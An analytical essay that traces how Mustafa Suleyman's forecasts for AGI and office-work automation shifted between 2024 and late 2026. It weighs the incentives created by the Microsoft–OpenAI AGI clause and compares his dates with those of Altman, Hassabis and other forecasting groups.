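Patel gave listeners a reason to distrust Altman's optimism. OpenAI could reportedly leave its deal with Microsoft once it reached AGI, so Altman had "a lot of incentives to say it's happening". By the same reasoning, Suleyman had an incentive to say AGI was further away, because he worked for Microsoft.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early because of one impressive model.

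Altman's incentive may have been weaker than this suggests. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. The agreement defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. If the report is right, Altman could not bring the exit any closer by telling Reddit users that current hardware was good enough.

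Patel asked Suleyman whether Microsoft had a backup plan in case OpenAI declared AGI and walked away. Suleyman said no and added that "it's very unclear what the definition of AGI is". That was true, but also convenient for Microsoft, which could contest a declaration more easily if nobody agreed on what AGI was.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract also barred Microsoft from AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them. When Patel asked him in December 2024 whether Microsoft would compete with OpenAI's next models, he said that Microsoft was working at GPT-4's scale, that each tenfold increase required a huge amount of infrastructure, and that the two companies would not duplicate the effort. He did not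 mention the cap, perhaps because the terms were confidential, and listeners could not have known that Microsoft had agreed to stay out of the "theoretical super intelligence quest" he was playing down.

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft announced a new agreement with OpenAI that freed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Nine days later, Suleyman launched a "superintelligence" team. He told Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, that the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models.

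The revenue-sharing arrangement was still due to end when the panel verified AGI, but the companies removed that condition in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, an article in The Decoder, a news site unrelated to the podcast.

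These terms gave both men a motive, but that does not prove either was insincere, and the order of events does not fit a cynical reading of Suleyman well. He was already calling the conversation about AGI overblown in January 2024, two months before he joined Microsoft, according to Mok (2024), in *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor*. His boldest forecast came in February 2026, when a verified AGI would still have cost Microsoft its share of OpenAI's revenue. But by then he was hiring researchers and buying chips to build superintelligence, and that spending is easier to justify if superintelligence is close. One can find a motive for almost any date he might have named, so the motives are little help in judging his forecasts.

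### His forecasts from mid-2024 to December 2026

Before the Decoder interview, Suleyman had made another forecast in generations, but of models rather than hardware. In mid-2024 he told the investor Seth Rosenberg that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would soon act on their own in narrow cases. Reliable agents would take two more model generations and up to 100 times as much computing power, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed*. He thought this might take another two years, until about mid-2026. He described accuracy as the obstacle, because models were right about 80% of the time and users would not trust an agent that was right less than 99% of the time.

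On 14 November 2025, two and a half weeks after the new agreement with OpenAI, Suleyman appeared on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl. Its host, Marina Mogilko, mentioned that Hassabis thought AGI was possible by 2030. According to the transcript, The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), Suleyman replied that human-level performance "at most tasks, I wouldn't say all knowledge tasks" was "quite likely in the next five years", or by November 2030. His examples included translation, research and project management. He also said that people used AGI and superintelligence "fairly interchangeably", with AGI perhaps a step before. A year earlier he had insisted that the two were very different.

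His forecast changed more sharply in February 2026, when he told the Financial Times that Microsoft was building "professional-grade AGI". Notes on the interview, *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), define this as a system that can do most of a regular professional's daily tasks. Speaking of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers who work at a computer, he said "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in IANS's *Most white-collar jobs to be automated in 12-18 months*. That puts the date between February and August 2027. Teams of such systems, able to run large institutions, would follow in two or three years, by early 2029 at the latest.

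The press again simplified Suleyman's forecast, this time making it bolder. The full headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) refers to the automation of "all white-collar work", but he had forecast the automation of most tasks. In May, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) mocked the forecast as part of the "AI hype train" and took it to mean that AI would completely absorb people's jobs.

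Angelo's article also collects evidence against the forecast. A 2025 Thomson Reuters report found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on narrow tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity. The evaluator METR found that AI made software developers take 20% longer on tasks. Models have improved a great deal since these studies, so they are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2027. They are more relevant to whether work will be "fully automated". A law firm has fully automated document review only when lawyers no longer redo the AI's work, and firms can take years to reach that point after the technology is good enough.

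On Decoder in June 2026, Patel read the Financial Times quotation back to Suleyman and asked whether that was still his timeline. "I said tasks," Suleyman answered, and "that does not mean jobs". He argued that sending an email and putting together a PowerPoint are tasks, and that a lawyer whose software does both still has a job, with more time for judgment. Patel objected that if AI does most of a lawyer's tasks, the practice of law will look totally different within a year, whatever happens to the jobs. When Patel asked about the timeline again, Suleyman repeated the distinction but neither confirmed nor withdrew the 12-to-18-month timeline.

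The distinction is sound, and Suleyman's wording in February supports it, since he said "tasks". But he also said "fully automated", which could understandably have worried an accountant who heard it.

In the same interview he said superintelligence was "just around the corner", without giving a date. He later told Patel that human-level performance across most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence" and that "a couple more big breakthroughs" were probably necessary. These statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant "just around the corner" loosely. He also redefined AGI as AI that is "as good as most people at most things", a lower bar than he set in 2024.

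Suleyman gave his latest forecast on 7 December 2026, at a Fortune conference in San Francisco. He said AI models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", "likely in '27, but certainly by '28". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, calls this slightly looser than the February forecast. It allows up to 16 more months, if "by '28" includes the whole of that year. "Many, if not most" also covers less work than "most", and the forecast no longer mentions automation. However, the standard of performance is higher, because AI now has to exceed human level. Two years earlier he had called "categorical declarations" about AGI over the top, but "certainly by '28" is itself categorical, although it concerns an easier target than AGI.

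### How far the forecast has moved

Suleyman's 2026 forecasts concern office work, so the fair comparison is with the separate forecast for knowledge work that he gave Patel in 2024. Comparing them with his 2024 AGI estimate would be misleading, because that estimate included physical labour.

| Date of forecast | Work covered | What AI would do | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Most human knowledge work | "Could likely" perform it | December 2029 to December 2034 |
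| November 2025 | Most tasks, but not all knowledge tasks | Reach human level | By November 2030 |
| February 2026 | Most tasks of white-collar professionals | Automate them fully | February to August 2027 |
| December 2026 | Many, if not most, digital knowledge tasks | Exceed human level | Likely 2027, certainly by 2028 |

The latest date in Suleyman's current forecast is the end of 2028, a year before the earliest date he gave in 2024. In two years, his outer limit has moved six years earlier. Narrower wording explains some of this shift, since "many, if not most, digital" tasks is less than "most human knowledge work", but it can hardly explain all six years.

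The outer limit moved unevenly. By November 2025 it was about four years earlier, at November 2030, still inside the 2024 window but near its early end. Over the next three months it moved more than three years earlier again, to August 2027, and the December 2026 forecast then made it 16 months later. The progress in coding that he described in June may explain why he changed his mind so quickly that winter, though he did not say so.

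He has also repeatedly forecast when AI will pass his "modern Turing test", which is fairly concrete and so avoids the trouble with definitions. In the test, an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, building a business and marketing it. In January 2024, as Mok reported, he expected AI to be able to run a business within five years, so by January 2029. According to a summary of another podcast, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he expected agents to pass the test within two years, around the end of 2027. Two months later, in the Financial Times interview, he thought models would pass it in 2026. The date came forward by about two years, and half of that change took two months, which suggests that he does not hold these forecasts very firmly.

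He has given no new date for AI that can also do physical work. He came closest when Mogilko asked him to imagine a kitchen in 2040. He said it would probably have a robotic arm mounted on the counter and, when pressed, that a humanoid robot was likely by then. Mogilko chose the year, and he was not giving the earliest possible date. But he expected AI to reach human level at most tasks by 2030 and was only fairly confident about a kitchen robot by 2040, so he still seems cautious about robotics, as he was in 2024.

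### What other forecasters did in late 2026

Like Suleyman, Hassabis has brought his dates forward. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, was two to three years away, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In June he had said three to five years. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) had reported his prediction as four years or sooner.

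Hassabis's predicted dates have changed less than these numbers suggest. "Three to five years" meant 2028 to 2030 in January 2025, and 2029 to 2031 when he repeated it in June 2026. His October forecast of late 2028 to late 2029 is within his January 2025 range.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, has moved further. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By the middle of the year the group had shortened its timelines only slightly more. In November, everyone who wrote its next update said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was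 a substantial deliberate slowdown. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported the same month that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Suleyman now looks cautious again beside these forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best AI researchers in the same year that he gives as likely for AI to handle most office tasks, though replacing the researchers is much harder. He also eased his forecast a little in December, while the others were tightening theirs. The difference is partly in their evidence. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, an effect that would reinforce itself. Suleyman argues mostly from the growth of training compute, which implies steadier progress.

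In December 2024 Altman expected AGI to "matter much less" than people thought, but on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 he said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He also called for governments to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, because he was not very confident that fully self-improving AI would go well. Suleyman expects self-improvement to help too, and told Axios in 2025 that Microsoft was pursuing it. But in June 2026 he told Decoder that the singularity, as he understood it, was decades away. The two men disagree more about this than they did about hardware in 2024, although Altman again gave no date.
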